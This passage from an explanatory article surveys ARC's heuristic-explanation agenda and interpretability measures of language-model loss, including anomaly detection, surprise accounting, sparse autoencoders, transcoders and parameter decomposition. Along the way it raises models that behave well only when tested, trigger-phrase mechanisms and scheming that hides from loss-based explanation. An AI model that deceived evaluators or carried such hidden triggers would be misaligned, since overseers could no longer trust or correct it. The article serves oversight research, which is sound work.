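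This is the least developed of the three uses. According to Winer, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and he cannot say how it would work. He describes it as "mostly on the back burner" while ARC works on why models achieve low loss. Other researchers have built and tested detectors without a full theory. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports that some detectors did well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks tested.

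### Base models whose training nobody observed

ARC's plan assumes that researchers can follow training from the beginning. Matolcsi raises the possibility that, when ARC has a working method, a company might still be only post-training a base model from 2024. He believes ARC's position was that this could be fatal to its plans, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

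Winer's reason for watching training comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Winer describes it as a way to rewrite a program so that no efficient observer can learn anything from the code beyond what the program returns for each input. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, studying the finished network would not reveal its internal structure, but someone who had watched the training could have recorded that structure as it formed.

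The argument concerns the worst case. It means that no method can be guaranteed to recover the structure of every finished network from its weights alone. Developers do not deliberately scramble their base models, so an ordinary base model may be easier to analyse than a scrambled one.

It might still be possible to explain an old base model if its developer kept good records. In the version of ARC's conjecture that deals with training, the explaining algorithm receives the random choices made during training, including the starting weights and the order of the data. With a record of these choices, the data and the training program, the developer could in principle repeat the run and build the explanation during it. This would take at least as much compute as pre-training the model again, and it would work only if the repeated run reproduced the old weights closely enough for the explanation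 to apply to them.

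## What counts as an explanation of a network's loss?

ARC's *AlgZoo*, which presents a collection of very small trained networks, defines an explanation of a network as a mechanistic estimate of the loss that training reduced. By this standard, anyone who claims to know why a network's loss is low should be able to work out the value of that loss from the weights.

### Estimating without extrapolating

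A mechanistic estimate is a number deduced from the structure of the network. For example, suppose a circuit has three independent inputs, each of which is 1 half the time. It returns 1 only if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1 and $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both 1. Mean propagation, a simple method that works gate by gate, treats the inputs to each gate as unrelated. Each pair is 1 a quarter of the time, so the method gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The true figure is 1/8, because the circuit returns 1 whenever all three inputs are 1. Mean propagation gets this wrong because both pairs contain $x_2$. If the advice includes that fact, an estimator can correct the figure without running the circuit on any input.

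Sampling is the usual alternative. We run the network on random inputs, average the outputs, and assume that untried inputs would give similar results. ARC uses an example to show why this is not an explanation. In it, a network takes a string of $n$ bits, and a crude analysis of its weights suggests an average output of 0 but reveals nothing else about its structure. We then run the network on a hundred inputs and get 1 every time. A sampler would report an average of 1, but a mechanistic estimator has to return $100/2^n$, because it counts the hundred outputs it has computed and keeps the default guess of 0 for the rest. If $n$ is 100, that is about $8 \times 10^{-29}$.

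A hundred 1s in a row are strong evidence that the network nearly always returns 1, so this answer may look absurd. ARC argues that the 1s are evidence that a reason exists but don't help us find it. If the network does always return 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation, and an estimator given that explanation as advice could return 1. The absurd answer shows that the explanation is missing. Similarly, we can measure a language model's loss very precisely on a million documents without knowing why it is low.

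Mike Winer of ARC's working rule is that a mechanistic estimator may never assume that behaviour it hasn't seen resembles behaviour it has. This applies even inside the network: if two neurons rise and fall together on 100 sampled inputs, the estimator may not assume that they do so in general. But it may use randomness to choose what to check. Winer's example is estimating the average, over the numbers up to $2^{30}$, of a function that equals +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. A sampler evaluates the function at $m$ random numbers and divides the sum by $m$. A mechanistic estimator could evaluate it at the same $m$ numbers but would divide the sum by $2^{30}$, presuming that the unchecked values average zero.

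The rule is strict because training has heavily optimised the weights to produce behaviour that looks good to us, and possibly to fool us. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass any number of sampled tests.

The default guesses in these examples come from what Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, call the presumption of independence. If we know nothing about how two quantities are related, we estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages:

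$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y].$$

Mathematicians already reason this way about primes. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. If we treat "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" as independent, we expect about $N/(\ln N)^2$ pairs of primes that differ by two. Accounting for known relationships between the two events, such as $x+2$ being odd whenever $x$ is, raises this estimate by about 30%. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs, but the estimate is still a reasonable best guess.

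The same reasoning predicts about $N/(\ln N)^2$ pairs of consecutive primes $x$ and $x+1$, which is badly wrong. One of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. We can always revise such an estimate if somebody notices a relationship it left out. ARC calls an argument a heuristic explanation if it assumes no structure except what someone has pointed out and yields a best guess instead of a proof.

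Nobody has a general procedure for evaluating such arguments. Christiano and colleagues list six properties a reasonable estimator should have, but they know of no estimator with all six. One property is that the estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates for its terms. They also expect that a valid new argument will sometimes make an estimate worse, for example by correcting only one of two errors that had cancelled out. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

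### Why not ask for a proof?

A proof would never need revising. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested proofs on very small networks. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, reaching an average accuracy of 99.92%, and then proved lower bounds on the transformers' accuracy.

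The researchers first worked out how one transformer does the task and confirmed that the others work the same way. Its attention mechanism gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next lower whole number, then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to those weights, so the model nearly always outputs the largest. The researchers then wrote proofs that used different amounts of this knowledge.

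| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it checks all 16.8 million inputs | about $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| The division of the network into three paths | about $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| The whole account of the mechanism | about $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first because it checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues showed that if the network is right on the relevant simple sequences, it must also be right on the more varied ones. The third proof takes 16 times less computation than the second, but its guarantee is much weaker.

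The transformers are equally accurate whichever proof we use. The guarantee weakens because a proof has to allow for the worst effect that any unexplained part of the network could have. In one case, the researchers simplified a matrix that is the product of several others, and the error was small. When they simplified each component matrix and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting guarantee worthless.

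The experiment did show that proofs can measure understanding, because among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was stronger when the simplified account was closer to what the network does. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to judge the accuracy and simplicity of an explanation found by other means. The method should also work for loss, since Gross and colleagues report that extending the proofs from the network's accuracy to the logarithm of the probability takes only a little extra work.

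ARC funded this research but considers proofs unworkable for large networks. One reason given in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* is that worst-case errors grow. Another is that the absence of structure is very hard to prove. For example, mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, because they see no reason for any digit to be favoured, but they cannot prove it. A large network has a vast number of incidental interactions that probably cancel out, and a proof would have to show that they do.

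ARC also produced a heuristic explanation of the transformer that finds the largest number. It roughly follows the second proof but estimates the errors instead of bounding them, and its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are. This is encouraging, but the network has only one layer and people already understood it well. Gross and colleagues suggest heuristic guarantees as a possible way to avoid the growth of errors.

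A heuristic estimate lacks the certainty of a proof. Suppose a chat model has an unnoticed mechanism that makes it help with break-ins whenever a request contains a certain phrase. A proved limit on how often the model helps with break-ins would still hold, but a heuristic estimate could be far too low.

### The matching sampling principle

Since a heuristic estimate has no guarantee, ARC judges it by comparing it with sampling. The expected squared error of an average of $k$ random samples is the variance of the output divided by $k$. If a chat model helps with 10% of break-in requests, the variance is 0.09, so 10,000 samples give a typical error of 0.3 percentage points. ARC writes $\varepsilon^2$ for $1/k$, so a smaller tolerance $\varepsilon$ requires more samples.

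The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that mechanistic estimates can do as well as this for any network. Its first version claims that every architecture $M$ has an estimator $G_M$ and that, for every setting $\theta$ of the weights, there is some advice π that meets four conditions for every $\varepsilon > 0$:

1. The advice is at most a constant multiple of the length of the weights: $|\pi| \le O(|\theta|)$.
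2. The estimator takes no longer than sampling, up to a constant factor: its run time is $O(\mathrm{Time}(M_\theta)/\varepsilon^2)$.
3. Its squared error is at most $\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)]$, which is the expected squared error of sampling.
4. The estimator is mechanistic.

This version would let the advice simply state the answer, which is why ARC adds the random context, written $c$. The estimator must now estimate the average output $\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]$ for a random $c$ that the advice cannot depend on. The third condition becomes

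$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G_M(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big],$$

and the other conditions stay the same. The left side is the estimator's squared error, averaged over questions. The right side is the average squared error of a sampler that runs the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times for each question.

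As *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out, the length limit prevents cheating by putting a table of every answer in the advice, provided there are enough questions. For 50-bit questions, the table would need about $10^{15}$ entries, roughly a thousand times the number of weights in a trillion-weight network. Advice that fits within the limit has to contain something that many of the answers have in common.

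The revised condition therefore defines a general explanation mathematically, as one piece of advice, written in advance, that works for most questions. For a base model, $c$ could be the opening of a document and $M_\theta$ the loss on the rest of it. Advice that gave only the overall average loss would fail, because a list of telephone numbers is much harder to predict than a nursery rhyme, and more computation would not correct the estimate for either.

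ARC requires an estimator only to match sampling because some networks contain randomness that nobody can explain. ARC gives the example of a circuit whose output depends on 10 bits in no particular pattern. An estimator with time to check only 512 of the 1,024 cases would do just slightly better than a sampler. ARC expects much larger gains over sampling for trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

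Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) proved in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that a mechanistic method beats sampling for one class of networks with random weights. The general conjecture is bold because, as they point out, it would let us estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the strengths of different strategies, without having the networks play. Their version of the conjecture applies only if the estimator also receives a record of how training or some other process selected the weights.

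### What "mechanistic" leaves open

The fourth condition still has no formal definition. Without that condition the principle would be trivial, because random sampling meets the conditions on length, time and error. In 2025 ARC offered a rough test, whether a method avoids random sampling, but admitted that the test was not entirely correct. Winer's rule from 2026 is better but still informal. ARC says that its researchers have strong enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic to guide their work. This may be good enough while a small group judges its own methods, but outsiders would need a definition to check a claim that somebody had explained a large model. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton suggested that the principle might provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, but it cannot do so until somebody defines "mechanistic".

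ARC's standard is also unusual because it requires neither that people be able to read the advice nor that the estimator be able to verify it. Suppose a developer tries many random settings of the weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. Nothing in the structure of the weights explains the high average, but someone who watched the search could record in the advice that the setting was lucky. ARC would let the estimator trust that record.

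Many people would hesitate to call this an explanation. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* describes defining an explanation as whatever improves our estimates as a substantial reframing, and expresses some doubt about it. It also lists two advantages of the definition. A numerical score does not depend on the reader's skill, and researchers could use it to automate the search for better explanations.

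### Is a behaviour chosen by post-training a random question?

The principle covers questions drawn at random, but the question of whether a chat model will help with a break-in was not drawn at random, because developers deliberately train the model to refuse. ARC's informal statement of the principle excludes only adversarially selected questions, and nobody chose this one to make the explanation fail. Even so, the formal guarantee may be of little use here, for two reasons.

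One problem is that the principle limits only the average error, so errors on rare kinds of question can be much larger. If a kind of question makes up a share $p$ of all questions, its average squared error can be up to $1/p$ times the overall limit. For a kind that accounts for one question in a million, getting the original limit back could take a million times as much computation. Researchers could avoid this by drawing many of the questions from the kinds they care about, but during pre-training they may not yet know which kinds those are.

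The other reason is that post-training selects for particular results. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 versions of the model's instructions and tests each on 100 requests. Suppose also that the number of refusals depends on details with no pattern, so it varies like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. For a version drawn at random, a guess of 50% is typically wrong by about 5 percentage points. But if the developer keeps the version with the most refusals, it will have refused about 66% of the requests, so a guess that doesn't account for this selection will be wrong by about 16 points.

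If the additional advice includes that this version was the best of 1,000, the estimator can correct its guess to about 66%. That fact takes little space, and even naming the chosen version takes only about 10 bits. This suggests that a behaviour produced by post-training can be treated like a random question once the advice describes how post-training selected it. But real post-training is much harder to describe than one choice among 1,000. It changes the weights through many small adjustments, and nobody has shown that an estimator could work out their combined effect without much computation.

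The problem would be worse if developers trained a model to reduce its estimated rate of failure, as ARC eventually hopes to do. Such training would favour weights for which the estimate was too low, so the questions would in effect become adversarial. Winer therefore says the plan needs an estimator that is robust to adversaries.

### Counting surprise

An estimate can match sampling and still leave much of a network unexplained. To measure what remains, ARC uses surprise accounting, which scores an explanation in bits:

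$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

The first term counts the facts about the network that the explanation relies on and that could have turned out otherwise. A fact that was one of two equally likely possibilities adds one bit. The second term measures how unlikely the network's behaviour would still be by chance, given the explanation. A longer explanation is therefore better only if it reduces the second term by more than it increases the first.

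ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and returns TRUE for all 256 combinations.

- With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the total is 256 bits.
- The last gate is an OR gate, which returns TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. Noticing this costs 1 bit and leaves $256 \log_2(4/3) \approx 106.25$ bits, for a total of 107.25.
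- One half of the circuit computes the exact opposite of the other half, so one of the two is always TRUE. It takes another 22 bits to check this gate by gate, after which no surprise remains. The total is 23 bits.

By this standard, even a lookup table can be a good explanation. If a network has memorised unrelated facts, a list of those facts may be the explanation of its behaviour with the least total surprise.

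ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. For example, choosing the best of 1,024 random networks takes 10 bits. If an explanation reduces the total surprise to the number of bits used to select the network, we have no reason to expect a better one.

### A network with ten weights

The smallest network that ARC analyses in *AlgZoo* has ten weights. It reads two numbers, $x_0$ and then $x_1$, and returns a score for each position. The higher score should mark the second-largest number, which with only two numbers is the smaller one. The network has two internal units, whose values after both numbers are

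$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{hh}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hi}x_0) + W^{hi}x_1\big),$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Multiplying $h$ by a third matrix, $W^{oh}$, gives the scores.

A perfect version that ARC built by hand makes the method easy to follow. All ten of its weights are +1 or −1. After the first number, its two units hold $u=\max(0,x_0)$ and $v=\max(0,-x_0)$, so $u-v=x_0$. After the second number, they hold

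$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_1-u+v)=\max(0,\;x_1-x_0),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;u-v-x_1)=\max(0,\;x_0-x_1).$$

The score is $h_1-h_2$ for the first position and $h_2-h_1$ for the second. If the numbers are 3 and 5, the units have values 2 and 0, so the scores are 2 and −2. The first position has the higher score, which is correct because 3 is the smaller number.

The trained network does nearly the same thing, and ARC deduced its accuracy in four steps:

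1. They rescaled the units so that the input weights became +1 and −1. This does not affect the network's answers, so it costs no surprise.
2. They checked the signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four weights in $W^{hh}$ was larger than 1 in size. These 14 checks cost 14 bits. It follows that the second score minus the first always has the form $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive and take different values in each of six wedge-shaped regions of the plane of possible inputs.
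3. In four of the regions, the network is always right if a particular one of the two coefficients is the larger. Checking this costs 4 bits.
4. In the other two regions, the network is accurate only if the coefficients are almost equal. They agree to within about one part in $2^{11}$, or 2,048, which costs 11 bits for each region and 22 in all.

The total is $14 + 4 + 22 = 40$ bits, and almost no surprise remains.

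The error rate follows from the last step. The correct boundary between the two answers is the line $x_0 = x_1$, but in the last two regions the network's boundary is tilted very slightly away from it. The gap between the two lines is an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian in each region, or 1/2,048 in total. The test inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is this angle divided by a full turn:

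$$\frac{1/2048}{2\pi} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}.$$

This is very close to the rate ARC measured. The deduction took only a handful of arithmetic operations, while sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision.

ARC considers the network fully understood because it thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that training applied. This claim is reasonable but not exact, because ARC inferred the amount of optimisation from how precisely the coefficients had to match. The analysis also explains accuracy, whereas training minimised the loss. ARC sets this difference aside because the two are closely related, but loss depends on how confident the network is, so estimating it would also require the size of the gap between the scores.

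The method amounts to checking every region, so it cannot work for deep networks. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the surprise of the explanation would soon far exceed the number of bits in the weights. ARC has not fully understood even a 432-weight network from the same family.

Surprise accounting could still help with rare mechanisms in a language model, such as one for imitating a cautious professional who turns down improper requests. Suppose this mechanism improves the prediction of one token in a million by 5 nats, or about 7.2 bits. Leaving it out of an explanation would barely change the estimated average loss. But if we add up the surprise for every token, as ARC does for the outputs of its circuit, the omission would leave roughly 40 million bits unexplained over the 5.5 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's main training run, because the mechanism would help with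 5.5 million of them. Adding the mechanism would therefore improve the explanation if it took fewer than 40 million bits to describe.

This partly answers Matolcsi's doubt about why a search for explanations would include details that barely affect the loss. It does not help with his hardest case, a model whose scheming does not improve its performance. Describing that scheming would add to the surprise of the explanation without making the loss any less surprising.

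## How much of a language model's loss has interpretability explained?

ARC's standard requires deducing a model's loss from its weights, which nobody has done for a real language model. Researchers usually apply an easier test. They replace part of the network with a more interpretable substitute, run the altered network on ordinary text, and measure how much the loss rises. A small rise means the substitute preserves most of what the original part contributed to prediction.

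### Measuring coverage by substitution

Many researchers report the result as a percentage called the loss recovered. It is calculated from three losses measured on the same text: the original model's loss, $L_{\text{model}}$; the loss with the substitute in place, $L_{\text{sub}}$; and the loss with a crude replacement that carries no information about the text, $L_{\text{crude}}$. A common crude replacement sets the part's output to zero.

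$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{crude}} - L_{\text{sub}}}{L_{\text{crude}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

The score is 100% if the substitute does no damage and 0% if it is no better than the crude replacement.

The choice of crude replacement can greatly change the score. Suppose a model has a loss of 2 nats, which rises to 3 nats with the substitute. If setting the part's output to zero raises the loss to 12 nats, the substitute recovers 9 of the 10 nats, or 90%. Fixing the output at its average value instead might raise the loss only to 4 nats, in which case the same substitute would recover 1 of the 2 nats, or 50%.

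The score also depends on how much of the network is replaced. Even a bad substitute may do little damage if it replaces only a small part, and replacing nothing would score 100%. The score does not measure how well anyone understands the substitute.

### Induction heads and sparse autoencoders

Early work looked for mechanisms in the network's own parts, such as attention heads, which are copies of the attention mechanism that run side by side in each layer. One well-known example is the induction head. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier "Aunt", which is "Sally", and makes "Sally" more probable as the next token. Names and phrases often recur in text, so this mechanism helps with many predictions.

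Few parts of a network are this easy to understand. Many units, or neurons, respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

Researchers try to undo this mixing with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few items from a long list of features. The version in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), works as follows:

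$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream at one position in the text, and $b$ is an offset. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every feature a score, TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and $W_{\text{dec}}$ turns the kept scores back into activations. Training brings the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to $x$.

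Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens' worth of activations from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The activations came from a single layer, five-sixths of the way through the network. Replacing them with the autoencoder's reconstruction recovered 98.2% of the loss, measured against a baseline of replacing them with zeros. But training a language model to the same loss as the altered GPT-4 would take only 10% of GPT-4's pre-training compute.

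Both figures can be true because a large increase in compute reduces the loss only slightly once a model is already good. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 1.97 nats for the full model. If developers used a tenth of the compute, by cutting the number of weights and the number of training tokens by the same factor, the predicted loss would be about 2.05 nats. Against a crude baseline of 10 nats, the smaller model would still recover 99% of the loss:

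$$\frac{10 - 2.05}{10 - 1.97} \approx 0.99.$$

Gao and colleagues preferred the compute comparison because setting the residual stream to zero raises the loss so much that even a very poor explanation gets a high score. The compute comparison is also easier to relate to capability, since a model trained with a tenth of the compute would be noticeably worse. But it is still based on the average loss.

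Adding features reduces the reconstruction error, but perhaps not to zero. The researchers' curves fitted the error much better when they included a term that doesn't shrink as features are added, and the researchers suggest that some of the activations may be unstructured noise. Larger models in the GPT-4 family also needed more features to reach the same error.

Even a good reconstruction is only a starting point for an explanation. The other layers of GPT-4 ran as before, so the autoencoder did not explain how the network computed these activations or used them. People can also misread individual features. Gao and colleagues describe one that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation that it is active on every "stop" is far too broad, but it scored highly on an automated test.

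### Replacing the computation between layers

Besides attention, a transformer layer usually has a feed-forward part, a small network that processes each position in the text separately. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained a cross-layer transcoder to imitate all of a model's feed-forward parts at once. Each of the transcoder's features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and the later ones. They then replaced the original feed-forward parts with the transcoder, keeping the original attention, and called the result a replacement model.

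The researchers tested this on an 18-layer research model, using a transcoder with 10 million features, 88 of them active at a typical token. The replacement model and the original had the same most probable next token on 50% of the test prompts. The researchers had kept only prompts on which the original's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text. But this measure leaves out the other probabilities, which also affect the loss.

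The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for this model. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chat model, it was 21.7%, even with 30 million features. These errors can build up from layer to layer.

To study one prompt, the researchers add back what is missing from each reconstruction and fix the attention at its values in the original model. This guarantees that the output matches the original exactly, so the match does not show that they have explained anything. They then graph how the features affect one another and the output, with the added corrections as error nodes. An error node can influence other nodes, but the graph does not show what caused it.

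One of their examples is close to the email case. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malicious software, garbling the spelling and capitals of the request, and the model refused. Features related to refusal were active just before the reply, but almost all the nodes for the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request.

Holding the attention patterns fixed leaves another gap. When the researchers gave Haiku the sentence about Aunt Sally, their graph showed that the model predicted "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but not why it attended to that earlier word, which older methods could explain. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed the model copying the letter B from the right option, but not how it identified 1945 as correct.

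Ameisen and colleagues also checked whether the graphs predict what happens when someone changes a feature's activity. One layer later, the predicted and actual effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Many layers later, the predictions were much worse, especially for the size of the effects. The graphs can suggest mechanisms for researchers to test, but they cannot replace the original model for reliably predicting its behaviour.

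### Training networks with fewer connections

We could train a network to be easier to interpret, instead of trying to interpret an ordinary one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to examine.

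They tested the networks on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of connected units (a circuit) that could do the task well when they froze every other unit at its average activation. The sparse network's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary network with the same pre-training loss.

One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit had 12 units and 9 connections, and it worked in two steps:

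1. An early feed-forward layer computes two values at the opening mark. One indicates that the token is a quotation mark, and the other indicates whether it is single or double.
2. A later attention head uses the first value to find the mark and copies the second value to the end of the text, where it determines the prediction.

A second circuit determines whether the network closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects whether the list is inside another list by averaging the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers realised that a very long list would dilute this average and should cause the network to close too few brackets. When they tested the full network on long lists, it made this mistake, as did ordinary networks of similar ability.

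This prediction is better evidence of understanding than a high loss-recovered score, because the researchers used the mechanism to work out how the network would behave on inputs they had not used to find it. We would want the same kind of result for the refusal, although the behaviour predicted here is much simpler.

The results cover only a small part of what these networks do. The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The four main parts of the quotation-mark circuit had 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task used nine of them. The main parts of the bracket-counting circuit had 283 connections, and the researchers thought this circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task to guide them.

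*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse networks one by one, which is not true of ordinary networks. This makes it more plausible that people could explain a whole sparse network without choosing tasks first.

The greatest obstacle is compute, because sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary ones of similar ability. Olmo 3 took 47 days to pre-train, so using 100 times the compute would take almost 13 years on the same cluster. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse networks ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones.

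The researchers therefore tried using a sparse network to study an ordinary one. They trained the two together with "bridges", simple maps that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse network's record of the type of quotation mark and translated this change into the ordinary network's activations, the ordinary network became much more likely to use the other type. A similar change for a different task had a weaker effect. These results are early, but they matter for our question because developers will want to explain the models they already have.

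### Taking the weights apart

Another approach is to split the weights of an ordinary network into simpler pieces. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the pieces should add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and each piece should be as simple as possible.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), extends this method to a small language model with four layers and 67 million weights. The researchers left out the table that converts between tokens and activations, which contains about 39 million of these weights. They split the other 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes to another. The model noticeably used only about 10,000 of the pieces. A separate network estimated which pieces were important at each position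 in the text, selecting 205 on average.

The loss depends on which pieces the researchers leave switched on. The table below shows the loss recovered, calculated from their results. The crude baseline is a model that gives all 50,277 tokens equal probability. The last column shows how far through pre-training the original model was when it had the same loss.

| Pieces switched on | Loss (nats) | Loss recovered | Equivalent training compute |
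|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 99.9% | 82% |
| Important pieces fully on, others at random strengths | 2.84 | 98.4% | 27% |
| Only pieces with some estimated importance | 2.94 | 97.2% | 12% |
| Only pieces with estimated importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 96.2% | 8% |

The 82% figure mainly confirms that the pieces add up to weights very close to the originals. That figure is measured with every piece switched on, so no prediction has been simplified. The 12% figure is a better measure of coverage because it comes from using only the roughly 205 pieces that are supposed to matter at each position.

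Bushnaq and colleagues compare their range of 8% to 27% favourably with the 10% for GPT-4, because they replaced nearly all the computation in their model, while the GPT-4 study replaced only the activations at one layer. Covering that much of a network is an advance, but their model is tiny by current standards. They also caution that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute with similar efficiency.

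They also compared their method with transcoders on the same small model. Their method gave a lower loss for the same number of active parts when each method used its usual training objective, but not when both used the same objective. Even then, it performed better under conditions that differed from its training.

It is unclear whether the method will work on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied it to a single weight matrix in Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion weights. They showed a language model four passages in which one piece was active and one passage in which a different piece was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. The language model was right 20% of the time, no better than guessing. It was right 62% of the time with pieces from their own method, which links each piece to a feature of the activations.

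This suggests that the newer method finds more coherent pieces in larger models. But the researchers decomposed only one matrix in each of three models, the largest with eight billion weights, so we cannot infer from their results how much of any model's total loss such pieces could explain.

### What a high score can miss

Rare cases barely affect the average loss, so they barely affect the loss recovered either. Suppose a mechanism reduces the loss on one token in a million from 10 nats to 0.1. The average then falls by only $9.9/1{,}000{,}000 \approx 0.00001$ nats. A substitute that reproduced everything in Bushnaq and colleagues' model except this mechanism would be completely wrong about this behaviour, but could still recover more than 99.999% of the loss by the measure in the table.

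Current substitutes are far less accurate than that. When Bushnaq and colleagues used only the pieces with some estimated importance, the loss rose by 0.23 nats, as much as about 23,000 such mechanisms contribute together. Much of the gap probably comes from small errors on common tokens, but we cannot tell from the average whether the gap also includes the mechanism behind a refusal.

We could measure the loss recovered only on the tokens where the behaviour occurs. If the crude replacement and the substitute without the mechanism both have a loss of 10 nats there, the substitute would score 0%. This is a much better test for a known behaviour, but someone first has to think of the behaviour and collect examples.

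A substitute can also reproduce the outputs without using the network's mechanisms. In an extreme example from Bushnaq and colleagues, we could invent a separate piece for each training text that makes the network return its original output, and declare that no other piece matters for that text. The loss on those texts would match perfectly, but the pieces would only be a table of answers and would not work on new text. Similarly, Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could reconstruct every activation perfectly using one feature at a time, without revealing any structure.

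Bushnaq and colleagues try to rule out such explanations by requiring that the unimportant pieces make no difference, whichever of them are switched on. Suppose the pieces in a set $S_1$ explain the output for a text $x_1$, and those in $S_2$ explain the output for $x_2$. If $f(x \mid S)$ is the network's output when only the pieces in $S$ are on, the two sets together should still give

$$f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1), \qquad f(x_2 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \approx f(x_2 \mid S_2).$$

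The table of answers fails this test because the piece for one text would interfere with the output for the other. The requirement matters for a general explanation of low loss because meeting it would let researchers combine explanations of individual predictions into one of the whole network.

The decomposition meets this requirement only in part. Bushnaq and colleagues used optimisation to search for the combination of supposedly unimportant pieces that would do the most damage when switched off or weakened. After 20 search steps, the altered model's probabilities diverged from the original's by 0.83 nats, and after 160 steps they diverged by 25 nats. A model that gave every token equal probability could diverge from the original by at most 10.8 nats. Some pieces that the explanation treats as irrelevant can therefore have a very large effect together.

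The explanation may still be useful. This kind of search can exploit tiny effects that would almost never combine by chance, and the researchers argue that demanding complete robustness would exclude some good explanations. They suggest requiring only that an explanation survive the changes people are likely to make, but they do not know how robust explanations of single predictions must be before they can be combined.

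There is also some evidence that their pieces are more than a table of answers. When they varied the number of available pieces by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, by contrast, used almost all their available features, often by splitting broad features into narrower ones.

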